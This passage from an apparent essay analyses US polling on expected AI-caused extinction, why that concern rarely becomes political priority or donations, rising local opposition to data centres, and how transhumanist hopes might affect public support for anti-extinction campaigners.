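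That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked it there did not expect extinction. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority (2 divided by 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 divided by 73). The published figures are rounded, but even with the most favourable rounding, only about one in nine of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two. Expecting AI to cause human extinction apparently has almost no effect on most voters' politics.

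Some respondents who told pollsters that disaster is almost certain may not have meant it, since the answer had no consequences for them and may have been a way to express dislike of AI. Others may have been thinking of a distant future, since neither Politico's "eventually" nor The Argument's "likely" specifies a date. This would fit what Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found when they had people rank extinction against healthcare and poverty.

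Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave the Associated Press another reason for doing nothing. He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to kill everyone, but seemed more worried that self-driving trucks might take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

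People act more readily when the threat is nearby and somebody can stop it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly, going from 42% to 39%. The second round ended on 19 July, so it couldn't show any effect of the warnings that September.

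By October, two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH's reprint of the ABC article. The Scottish campaign against data centres grew faster than PauseAI, perhaps partly because a council can refuse a data centre but has no vote on superintelligence.

Pollsters have asked a lot about worry but very little about whether people have given money or time, though donor numbers give some idea. If 38% of at least 250 million American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is about 95 million people. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors in its history. Even if all of them were American, there would be only one for every 20,000 very concerned adults. MIRI is a small organisation that many worried people have never heard of, but even allowing for that, the gap between concern and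 donating is large. PauseAI's best week for sign-ups followed Coxon's warning, so alarming news brings in recruits, though only a tiny fraction of the people it alarms.

### Would the supporters' hopes put people off?

Most Americans share the transhumanists' hope for medical progress. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 43% of people under thirty, perhaps because older people expect to need the treatments sooner. Respondents to the 2012 transhumanist poll, by contrast, cared a great deal about living longer even though most were under thirty.

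Support seems to weaken when the technology would change what people are. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that, in the Chapman survey, Americans were more hopeful than afraid about medical advances that help people live longer, but more afraid than hopeful about companies genetically engineering babies. These results don't show what people would think of uploading a mind or living for centuries, and "live longer" could mean reaching ninety in good health.

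Polls about the Singularity itself are hard to find. Perhaps the nearest is a question that YouGov asks twice a year, and Our World in Data tracks, on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. It measures what people expect, not what they want. In Politico's poll, only 31% wanted companies to keep building more advanced AI, even though the question mentioned the benefits. Supporters who want the Singularity soon therefore want something that most of the public does not, at least at the present pace.

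Transhumanist hopes put less public support at risk for people who campaign against extinction, because most of them don't campaign on those hopes. Promising to cure diseases would probably help them, since it would show that they don't hate technology. It would probably hurt them to promise to replace human beings with something better, and critics who describe the whole movement as an attempt to build posthumans in effect rely on that reaction. Company leaders who promise to end disease have a different problem, which is that three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them.

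A pollster could test the effect by showing the same extinction warning to two random halves of a sample and telling only one half that the speaker hopes to upload her mind. The test would have to include people of both parties, because a Republican who distrusts Sam Altman and a Democrat who distrusts Peter Thiel could both believe the warning less for reasons unrelated to uploading.
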